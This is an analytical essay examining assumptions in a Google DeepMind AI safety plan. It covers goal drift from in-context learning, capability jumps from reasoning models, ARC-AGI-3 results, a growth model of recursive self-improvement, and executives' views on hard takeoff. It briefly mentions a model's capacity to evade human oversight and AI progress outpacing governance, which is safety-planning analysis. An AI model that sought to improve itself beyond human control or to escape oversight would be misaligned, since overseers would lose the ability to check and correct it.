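They made this choice partly because the reasoning a model does while in use seemed far too weak in 2025 to change its goals. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that AI would lag behind people for a long time at meta-learning, or learning how to learn. An early version of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested that skill with puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI. Current designs also process long stretches of training text in parallel, which makes training fast but limits how many steps of reasoning they can perform one after another. Shah and colleagues therefore thought that strong enough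 reasoning in use might not arrive without "significant architectural innovation".

That is close to what Hassabis expects for continual learning and invention. His colleagues put off addressing the risks of similar abilities, partly because those abilities would need breakthroughs. If he is right that such breakthroughs will arrive in the next few years, that reason for waiting becomes much weaker.

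His definition of AGI sharpens the conflict. In discussing superintelligence, Shah and colleagues say their plan does not address in-context learning strong enough to produce novel concepts, a capability they say humans have. AGI as he defines it, a system with all human cognitive abilities, would have it too. Even Exceptional AGI, the level they plan for, can learn new skills as well as the top 1% of skilled adults can, and it is hard to see how a system could do that if it learned only weakly while in use.

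But the overlap is only partial. Continual learning would probably change a model's weights, and a developer who controls those changes can test the model before and after each one. The developer has no such opportunity when a model forms a new concept halfway through a task. Whether a breakthrough in continual learning falls within the plan may therefore depend on who controls the updates.

Shah and colleagues can reply that they always meant to revise the plan. Albanie told Filan it was "highly likely" that the laboratory would replan within the five years. In the paper, they ask developers to keep monitoring meta-learning to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible, and they expect many of their techniques to extend to goal drift. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, because a plan from April 2025 did not have to solve every problem that might exist in 2029. But monitoring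 only helps if the warning comes early enough to do the research, and in discussing goal drift they give no test score at which that research should start.

### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models are the most recent technique of comparable importance. Developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

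Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and recalculates the other scores as it adds models and benchmarks. The table lists each model that set a new record around the time reasoning models arrived, using Epoch's data from 1 September 2026.

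| Model | Release | Index | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |

The best score rose by almost 13 points in six months. No later model in the data beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points. Among record-setting models, Epoch's fitted lines rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. By this measure, reasoning immediately added roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, and then more than doubled the rate.

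A forecaster might have been surprised by o1, which scored clearly above Epoch's 90% range for the next model without reasoning, but probably not by o1-mini, which scored within it. However, Epoch fitted that range to models released as late as February 2025, so nobody could have used it as a forecast at the time.

The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If that date is right, something other than reasoning models must have started the acceleration, and Epoch also mentions a growing focus on reinforcement learning as a possible cause. But when there is a sudden rise, a fit with two connected lines tends to place the bend before it, because the steeper line has to start early to reach the later points.

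Shah and colleagues tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Reasoning models easily meet the condition on frequency, since the index shows only one such episode between early 2023 and mid-2026. It is harder to judge whether the surprise was too large. The gain from June to December equals about two years of progress at the rate of models without reasoning, but a combined index cannot show whether models went from being unable to do some dangerous task to doing it reliably.

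Generality is the most doubtful condition, because the index combines many kinds of task. The improvement was broad but not universal. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the length of task that AI systems can complete, as estimated by the organisation METR. But one of the four measures Epoch AI examined, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

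Shah and colleagues describe reasoning models as chatbots with somewhat higher capabilities and cite o1 as part of a trend towards more flexible systems. They presumably think their plan can handle a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models, so one missing idea with a similar effect would not worry them much, though two in quick succession might.

### What the time trend leaves out

Continuity concerns gains relative to inputs, but Epoch's index tracks progress by date. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, it doubles about 3.5 times a year, so a rise of 6 points a year on the index works out to about 1.7 points per doubling. At that rate, the rise from 130 to 142.7 would have required inputs to grow about 170-fold in six months, when they usually grow a little over threefold in that time.

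Whether reasoning models were a jump depends on which inputs one counts. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer generates about fifty times as much text as one that answers directly. Much of the apparent jump may disappear if computing time per question counts as an input, but it probably remains if only training compute does. The two kinds of compute are not interchangeable, so one cannot simply multiply them. Outsiders also often lack the training figures, and Shah and colleagues had to rely on estimates even for GPT-4.

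Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. It concludes that better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. But Epoch infers the contribution of software from gains that extra compute does not explain, so using it to measure research effort would automatically make progress look smooth. A better test of continuity would require laboratories to record research effort separately, for instance as researcher-hours and compute spent on experiments.

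### ARC-AGI-3 and the postponed risk

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that OpenAI used in its memory experiment, have risen much less regularly than the index. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a solution. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard test software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores in between come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

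| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 0.4% | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Released after Epoch's data |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score almost the same on the index, but Opus 5 scores nearly four times as high on the games. This supports Shah and colleagues' claim that broad ability can grow steadily while a single skill improves suddenly.

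Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. For each completed level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 40 scores 6%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 10 scores 100%. But ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works, so much of the rise must come from understanding more games.

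The test conditions matter at least as much. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of preserving reasoning and summarising old material. François Chollet, a cofounder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for AI agents, claims 99.95% with Opus 5, but the result is its own. The 62.7% score is the best one for comparing models, and the higher scores show how much a better scaffold can help.

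It is also unclear how general the leap was. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in capabilities, but that compares successive models. Without knowing how much compute and targeted research went into Astra, nobody can tell whether it was a jump relative to those inputs.

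The results are more directly relevant to Shah and colleagues' decision to put off goal drift. They had cited ARC-AGI as a test of the skill in which AI lagged. Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra made up an algebraic shorthand during play and used it to write itself notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The shorthand is a modest example of a model building new representations while in use, which the plan defers.

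It is still far from goal drift. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in the results suggests that Astra's own goals changed. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. But one of the reasons for waiting has quickly disappeared. The best score on the standard software rose from below 2% at the end of May to above 60% in early September, so a laboratory that reviewed its postponed risks once a year could have missed the entire change.

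## The accelerating improvement assumption

A laboratory that reviews its postponed risks once a year would fall even further behind if AI systems did the research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which would make the software still more efficient.

Shah and colleagues treat this loop as "a serious factor in our planning" but give no probability of their own. They claim only that the loop is plausible, so a critic would have to show that it is too unlikely to be worth preparing for. That is much harder than showing that it probably won't happen.

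The idea goes back at least to 1959, when Good wrote that a sufficiently capable machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one and so set off an explosion. He suspected there would be little warning, because no machine would be really useful until it was close to the critical level. But AI systems became useful for programming long before they could do research without people, so laboratories can measure progress toward that point.

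### The growth model

Shah and colleagues use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of compute. The left side of the equation is its growth rate.
- *I* is the research input, the amount of research going on at a given time.
- *λ* (lambda) is the return to doing more research at once. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
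- *β* (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become. If *β* is 0.5, the same research produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient.
- *θ* (theta) is a constant for how productive research is overall.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, *c*. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* = *c* × *A*. Putting this into the equation and multiplying both sides by *A* gives

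d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^*γ*, where *γ* = *λ* − *β* + 1.

Each improvement adds researchers but also makes the next idea harder to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the extra researchers more than offset the added difficulty, *γ* is above 1, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. Economists call the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* the returns to research, so the condition is that *r* exceeds 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, so *A* would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing else intervened. Shah and colleagues rely here on a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, who call this outcome "foom" and the opposite "fizzle".

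Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the previous one. With *β* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.2, *λ* is 0.6 and the factor is about 0.93. With *r* = 0.83, *λ* is 0.415 and the factor is about 1.06. The table's unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
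| Fifth | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Tenth | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| All ten together | 7.5 | 10 | 13.2 |

The words "foom" and "fizzle" exaggerate the difference. If the first doubling takes eight months, the recent pace for language models, ten doublings take five years with *r* = 1.2 and almost nine with *r* = 0.83. In the hyperbolic case (*r* = 1.2), the infinite sequence of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first one, so the explosion is still ten years away.

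The initial jump in research input from automation may matter more than *r*. Suppose switching to AI researchers raises research input tenfold. With *λ* = 0.6, the growth rate rises fourfold (10^0.6), the first doubling takes two months instead of eight, and ten doublings take 15 months. Even with *r* = 0.83, the first doubling takes about three months and all ten take about three and a half years, about half as long as at the old pace. Progress slows with every doubling but returns to the old pace only after about sixteen. A safety team could therefore still face several years of unusually fast change in a "fizzle".

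### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *λ* and *β* separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If a field has to double its research input every year to double its efficiency every year, *r* is 1.

Erdil and colleagues found the best data in computer chess, where they estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so even the chess data do not rule out hyperbolic growth. They also studied computer vision, linear programming, reinforcement learning, and programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. The median estimate for these fields was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

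So the evidence is compatible with both outcomes, which is enough for Shah and colleagues' argument. It is also indirect, since chess programs have one clear measure of success and small teams can test ideas cheaply. Research on the largest AI models differs in both respects.

Shah and colleagues point out two simplifications in the model that bias its result in opposite directions. The model overestimates growth by treating research as purely a matter of thinking, although AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Suppose research input is the square root of AI labour times experimental compute, and the compute is fixed. Doubling the AI labour then raises the input by only 41%, which halves the effective value of *r*. The case with *r* = 1.2 behaves as if *r* were 0.6, and ten doublings take 20 times as long as the first one, instead of 7.5 times. The slowdown is smaller if better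 software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

The other simplification, fixed compute, makes growth look too slow, because companies keep buying chips. If compute grows at a constant rate and *r* is below 1, software efficiency in the model eventually grows at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that rate, or 4.9 times for *r* = 0.83. If compute doubled every seven months, software efficiency would eventually double about every six weeks, although it would take several years to approach that pace. So even if *r* is below 1, which rules out an explosion on fixed compute, software could still improve very fast while the supply of chips is growing.

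### Economists and AI researchers

Many economists do not expect such acceleration. William Nordhaus argued in 2021 that rapid growth depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. If design accounts for a tenth of the cost of a house, free design makes the house only 10% cheaper. He concluded from past economic data that growth of 20% a year is at least a century away. Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years. Economists surveyed by Christensen and colleagues in 2018 expected the world economy to grow by 2% a year until 2100.

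Others think explosive growth is quite possible. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed twelve arguments and gave even odds that AI would speed up economic growth roughly tenfold by the end of the century. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) thought it more likely than not that AI would bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

The assumption is about AI, but much of this dispute is about the whole economy. Nordhaus and Acemoglu could be right about output even if AI software improved very quickly, because hospitals and building sites would take years to use it. A safety team would still have to deal with the software during those years. A forecast of explosive economic growth likewise supports the assumption only indirectly.

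Davidson's 2023 model addresses the question more directly. He estimated the time between AI that could do 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI that could do nearly all of it. His median was three years, during which effective compute would grow 10,000-fold. At the elevenfold yearly growth implied by Shah and colleagues' figures, the same increase would take a little under four years, so his median requires AI progress to be only moderately faster than it already is. The change seems fast mainly because so much human work lies between those two levels of capability.

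AI researchers give the possibility some weight in surveys. In every survey since 2016, most respondents have thought it at least about as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. In the latest survey, the median estimate of the chance of explosive growth within two years of that point was 20%. These answers are weak evidence because researchers know AI better than the economics of growth, and because both questions assume a milestone that the respondents did not expect until the 2040s. Still, a 20% chance would be more than enough to justify preparation.

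### How strong the loop was in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the loop directly. They looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay the same. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough for this but was getting stronger.

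They divide the loop into three links: research makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1.

For the link from research to software, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. For the link from software to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. If *r* is 1, software that is 15% more efficient needs 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if adopting the newer model had raised its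 research productivity by at least 15%.

Nobody has measured this last link well. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would require a roughly tenfold gain.

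Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also an engineer's estimate of their own work, and that work is only part of what research requires. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the loop may have strengthened over that time. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, productivity would have risen 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. The calculation also uses productivity figures for one Claude model and index scores for another.

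The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold figure from a study of pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. They also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the entire process, and Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks gave about sixfold. The table shows what each figure would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* | Research gain needed per index point |
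|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the higher estimates, a 9% gain would be about enough or more than enough. However, research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31%. "Not yet" is still a reasonable reading of the data, but different assumptions could easily reverse it.

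### Acceleration that stalls or stays narrow

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce short growth spurts. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls to 50.5% of its original level. Efficiency almost doubles, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other process. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

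Compute may limit the gains as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that much of the past progress in algorithms helps mainly in large training runs. As an extreme case, they model capability as training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and software efficiency. If compute is 4 and efficiency is 8, capability is 16. Raising efficiency to 80 leaves capability at 16, but doubling compute raises it to 64.

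This complicates Shah and colleagues' view that fixing compute makes their growth model conservative. Researchers have estimated *r* from periods when compute was growing quickly. If some improvements worked only because of that growth, the estimates are too high for a lab whose chip supply has stopped growing.

AI's improvement might also accelerate only on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Economic output would then change much less than benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would ease concerns about safety less than concerns about employment, because success at finding and exploiting software flaws is also easy to check. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress if, for example, an AI researcher discovered how to make models learn efficiently after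 release.

Forecasters disagree less than it seems, partly because they are answering different questions. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and people with excellent forecasting records gave a median 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Both forecasts could be right. Cunningham and colleagues stress that full automation does not guarantee acceleration, since the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI researchers improve.

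### A leap in time without a jump in inputs

Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that AI systems that can do research at an expert level would cause a large, discontinuous jump in capabilities in calendar time, though not relative to inputs.

For example, suppose in the growth model that a laboratory switches on its AI researchers overnight, raising research input tenfold, with *λ* = 0.6 as before. Efficiency starts growing by about 1.2% a day instead of about 0.3%, with no jump that night. But a team that tests the software every three months, and is used to gains of 30%, finds at the next test that efficiency has nearly tripled.

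Each unit of research now produces less progress. The laboratory is doing ten times as much research, but efficiency is growing only four times as fast because many of the AI researchers duplicate one another's work. A graph of efficiency would bend sharply up at this point if plotted against time, but down if plotted against total research.

However, the example cannot show that the continuity assumption is true, because the equation assumes that research produces smooth progress, whereas real discoveries come unevenly. Suppose that one idea in every 10,000 researcher-years raises capabilities abruptly. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers would have such an idea about once a decade. If it ran AI researchers that did the work of 20,000 people, it would have one every six months.

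Surprises would be no more common for a given amount of research, but the laboratory's ability to handle them would depend on how much safety work it could do in six months.

### Safety work at the same speed

Shah and colleagues expect safety research to change in stages. At first, AI tools will help people with their work. People will then hand over increasingly complex research and engineering tasks, until AI systems do the vast majority of the thinking. Shah and colleagues think risk will be elevated during this transition, because people will have to make decisions quickly while still learning what they can delegate.

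People would still need to check the results. Suppose that a safety project takes ten weeks, including two weeks of human checking. If AI systems do the other eight weeks' work in a day, the project still takes more than two weeks, so safety work becomes less than five times as fast. If the research that makes models more capable becomes ten times as fast, safety research would fall behind, however many AI systems the laboratory assigns to it. This is why Shah and colleagues put so much emphasis on helping people verify AI-produced safety research efficiently. Faster checking would help more than further automating work that already takes only a day.

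The laboratory also has to notice the acceleration early enough to reorganise its work. It does this using the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, explains why the framework has separate thresholds for the acceleration and the automation of AI research. One danger is that AI progress becomes too fast for human oversight and governance to respond. The two capabilities would probably appear together, but either could increase some of the risks by itself. For example, a model could make every human researcher three times as fast without automating research, or replace researchers without speeding research up.

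The latest results are for Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model Google announced on 30 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that AI is taking over some components of the work, with people still involved. According to the summary quoted by Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons information and evading human oversight. The summary does not include the AI research thresholds in that list.

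Google's two findings are compatible. If programming is 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 64% as long as before. Google's engineers already use Argon every day for debugging, moving large bodies of code to new systems and designing algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. This is a small, real example of the loop, because the company gets more capacity from the same machines.

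Google's assessment of research automation is a judgement about the whole laboratory rather than a test score. Mowshowitz sees the same trend towards overall judgement at OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe, and he complains that no company will commit to anything. Google's report has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but not for research automation. Outsiders would find the research automation assessment hard to repeat anyway, because it depends on how Google's own staff work.

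End-to-end speed is also a late warning sign. Suppose AI does its share of research tasks a hundred times as fast as people. Research as a whole is then only twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, about nine times as fast at 90%, about fifty times at 99%, and a hundred times at 100%. Most of the acceleration comes with the last few tasks, so a laboratory that waited for a large overall effect would have little time left to respond. Google's second finding, about which components AI has taken over, is more useful to track.

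## What the leaders say about self-improving AI and the speed of change

In public, Hassabis has been more cautious about self-improving AI than about AGI. In January 2026 he said it was unknown whether AI systems could run the whole research loop without people. But he also says AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which sounds like a forecast of runaway progress.

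The two statements are compatible because they concern different questions. Whether AI can improve itself without people is separate from how fast its capabilities would then rise, and from how fast society would change. A laboratory could automate all its research and still progress at the old pace if new ideas became harder to find. Capabilities could rise quickly while hospitals and courts took ten years to make use of them. Society could also change very quickly without any self-improvement, if people built one highly capable system and businesses adopted it within a few years.

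People use the word "singularity" for all of this. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, defines it as the hypothetical point at which AI systems can improve themselves faster than people can understand or control. Hassabis was talking about society when he used the phrase "foothills of the singularity". According to McDowell, he explained at Stanford in May 2026 that he meant the period around the arrival of AGI, which he expects to transform life so much that it will amount to a new human era. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk both say that the singularity has already begun. Musk's evidence is that AI is already superhuman at many things, which is about its present abilities, not whether it can improve itself.

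### Whether AI can improve itself without people

Hassabis gave his fullest answer at Davos in January 2026, in a joint interview with Amodei. Amodei expected models that are good at programming and AI research to help build the next generation of models, which would speed up each round of development. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited the model's. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He expected chip manufacturing and training time to slow this loop, but found it very hard to see how the whole process could take longer than a few years.

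Hassabis agreed that the loop could work in programming and mathematics. He thought closing it fully was possible but unproven, and that doing so in some fields might require AGI. If so, self-improvement in those fields cannot produce AGI, although a partial loop in programming could still help.

In May, Hassabis told Axios that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds, as its own comment, that systems were not yet improving by themselves. Hassabis said that all the leading labs were focused on self-improvement, which would clearly speed up their research but also carried risks. In August, Axios wrote that the industry had still not achieved full self-improvement, because people chose the research goals. Anthropic, however, said that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and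 engineering.

The other leaders have said less. Suleyman suggested in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, a year after he left Google, that an AI system should not update its own code without human oversight, and that such work might need a licence. His suggestion concerns what developers should allow and does not address what AI will be able to do. Kavukcuoglu does not seem to have said publicly whether he expects the self-improvement loop to close, although he now runs the laboratory that is trying to close it.

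Hassabis's main reason for doubt is that many results outside programming and mathematics are hard to check. A chemist may have to make and test a compound to find out whether a prediction about it was right. The table uses rough, invented times to illustrate how much this matters.

| What the system tries | Time to learn whether it worked | Attempts a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a small program | 1 minute | 525,600 |
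| A new training method on a small model | 1 day | 365 |
| A new compound in a laboratory | 2 weeks | 26 |
| A new training method on a full-size model | 3 months | 4 |
| A new drug in patients | 5 years | 0.2 |

A laboratory can run many attempts at once, but those attempts can't build on each other's results. In the slow fields, a smarter AI system would have to get more out of each attempt, because it could not run many more attempts.

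This is a good argument against expecting AI to automate all of science quickly. It is much weaker as an argument about AI research, where researchers can test most ideas on small models before trying the best ones at full size. A laboratory doesn't need faster chemistry experiments to improve its language models. Hassabis more or less accepts this. He said the loop could work in programming and mathematics, but that it was an open question how far those two fields could go towards solving the natural sciences.

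### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's own example of AI improving AI is AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms, which the company announced in May 2025. That summer, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis described it as a language model that proposes solutions, combined with an evolutionary search. He said researchers studied evolutionary programs closely in the 1990s but never got them to develop properties that were not already in the material they started with. A language model might overcome this, he explained, because it can suggest sensible changes to a program instead of random ones.

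The search works as follows:

1. A person supplies a program that already works and a test that gives any version of it a score.
2. The language model reads some earlier versions with their scores and writes new ones.
3. A computer runs the new versions and scores them.
4. The system keeps the promising ones, which the model can then change or combine in the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing which machine in Google's data centres should take which computing job. A poor choice might give a machine two jobs that use all ten of its processor cores but only 40 of its 100 gigabytes of memory. The other 60 gigabytes then sit idle, because no other job can run without a core. Google said that the new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini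 into pieces that suit the chips. This made the multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result also involves matrix multiplication. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, a podcast with the head of the laboratory's science work, mentions that the system improved on a method about fifty years old. The older method needs 49 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, while AlphaEvolve's needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

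These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small compared with ordinary progress. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a 1% saving equals three and a half days of progress.

The loop itself contributed even less. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so faster training of Gemini could eventually lead to a better AlphaEvolve. If training Gemini 1% faster made AlphaEvolve 1% more productive, a second project of the same kind would save 1.01% instead of 1%. The loop accounts for only the extra 0.01 percentage points, which would disappear if the second saving were even slightly harder to find.

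Google also said that AlphaEvolve had cut the engineering time for this kind of work from weeks to days, which may be more important. A tool that did the same for most of a laboratory's projects would let the laboratory do more research, and that could speed up progress even if each project saved only 1%. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that freed memory in Google's data centres in 2026 are a step in this direction, because they were general-purpose agents that both found and applied the changes. But in the same period Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research.

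Hassabis told Fridman that AlphaEvolve was very good at improving something specific, but that "make a better version of yourself" would be too vague an instruction for it. He doubted that a system like it could have invented the transformer in 2017, and said no system had unequivocally shown that it could make such leaps. He thought research taste, the judgement scientists use to choose questions and experiments, would be one of the hardest things to reproduce in AI.

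The transformer is a useful test of his argument because the idea was hard to come up with but quick to check. The larger of the two original models trained in three and a half days on eight chips and translated measurably better than earlier systems. An automated laboratory could therefore try thousands of designs of that size without any taste. This would not always work, because judging every idea by a small experiment would have ruled out transformers for images, which need a lot of data to beat their rivals. Taste would help most with ideas like that, where somebody has to commit a lot of compute to a design that looks mediocre in small experiments.

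A laboratory could also test Hassabis's doubt by training a model only on text written before the transformer was introduced in 2017 and asking it for a better way to process language. This would be much easier than the Einstein test because there is far more text from before 2017 than from before 1911, and the laboratory could check an answer by training a model with it.

### How fast capabilities would rise

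When Fridman asked whether AGI might look like a self-improving program, Hassabis said he was not sure such a program was even desirable, "because that's a kind of hard takeoff scenario", meaning one in which AI capabilities rise very quickly. He did not say how quickly, or how likely he thought this was.

He was clearer about what would prevent one. Fridman suggested that a system making one small improvement after another would gradually slow down, and Hassabis agreed that it would if small improvements were all it could make. For example, if the first round adds 10 points to a capability score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20, however many rounds the system completes. Running the rounds faster only brings the system close to that limit sooner. A new idea on the scale of the transformer would start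 another series of gains, which could take the total past 20.

On this view, self-improvement can keep accelerating for long only if AI systems can also find the big ideas. But this view may understate what small improvements can do. Developers make thousands of them to many parts of a system, and each part has its own limit. The overall rate of improvement therefore depends on how quickly the remaining gains get harder to find, and the estimates of the returns to research don't settle that.

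Hassabis seems to expect a gradual approach to AGI. In May 2026, according to Semafor, he saw the growing autonomy of AI systems as a key step in gradual progress towards the singularity, and said that programming agents were starting to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. Progress could still be rapid after a gradual approach to AGI, especially if closing the self-improvement loop in some fields requires AGI.

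At Davos he also said that robots and other hardware in the loop might limit how fast systems could improve themselves. A robot arm, for example, can try only so many grips in an hour. Such a limit would slow progress towards AGI as he defines it, but not necessarily progress in software, and software could become dangerous well before robots worked.

Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that Hassabis mentioned two more things that week that might slow progress and act as natural guardrails. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, was scarce, and companies were publishing less of their research. The memory shortage limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, but it would ease as manufacturers built more factories. Secrecy slows the spread of ideas between laboratories, but a laboratory that had automated its own research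 would depend less on what others published, so secrecy might help it keep its lead.

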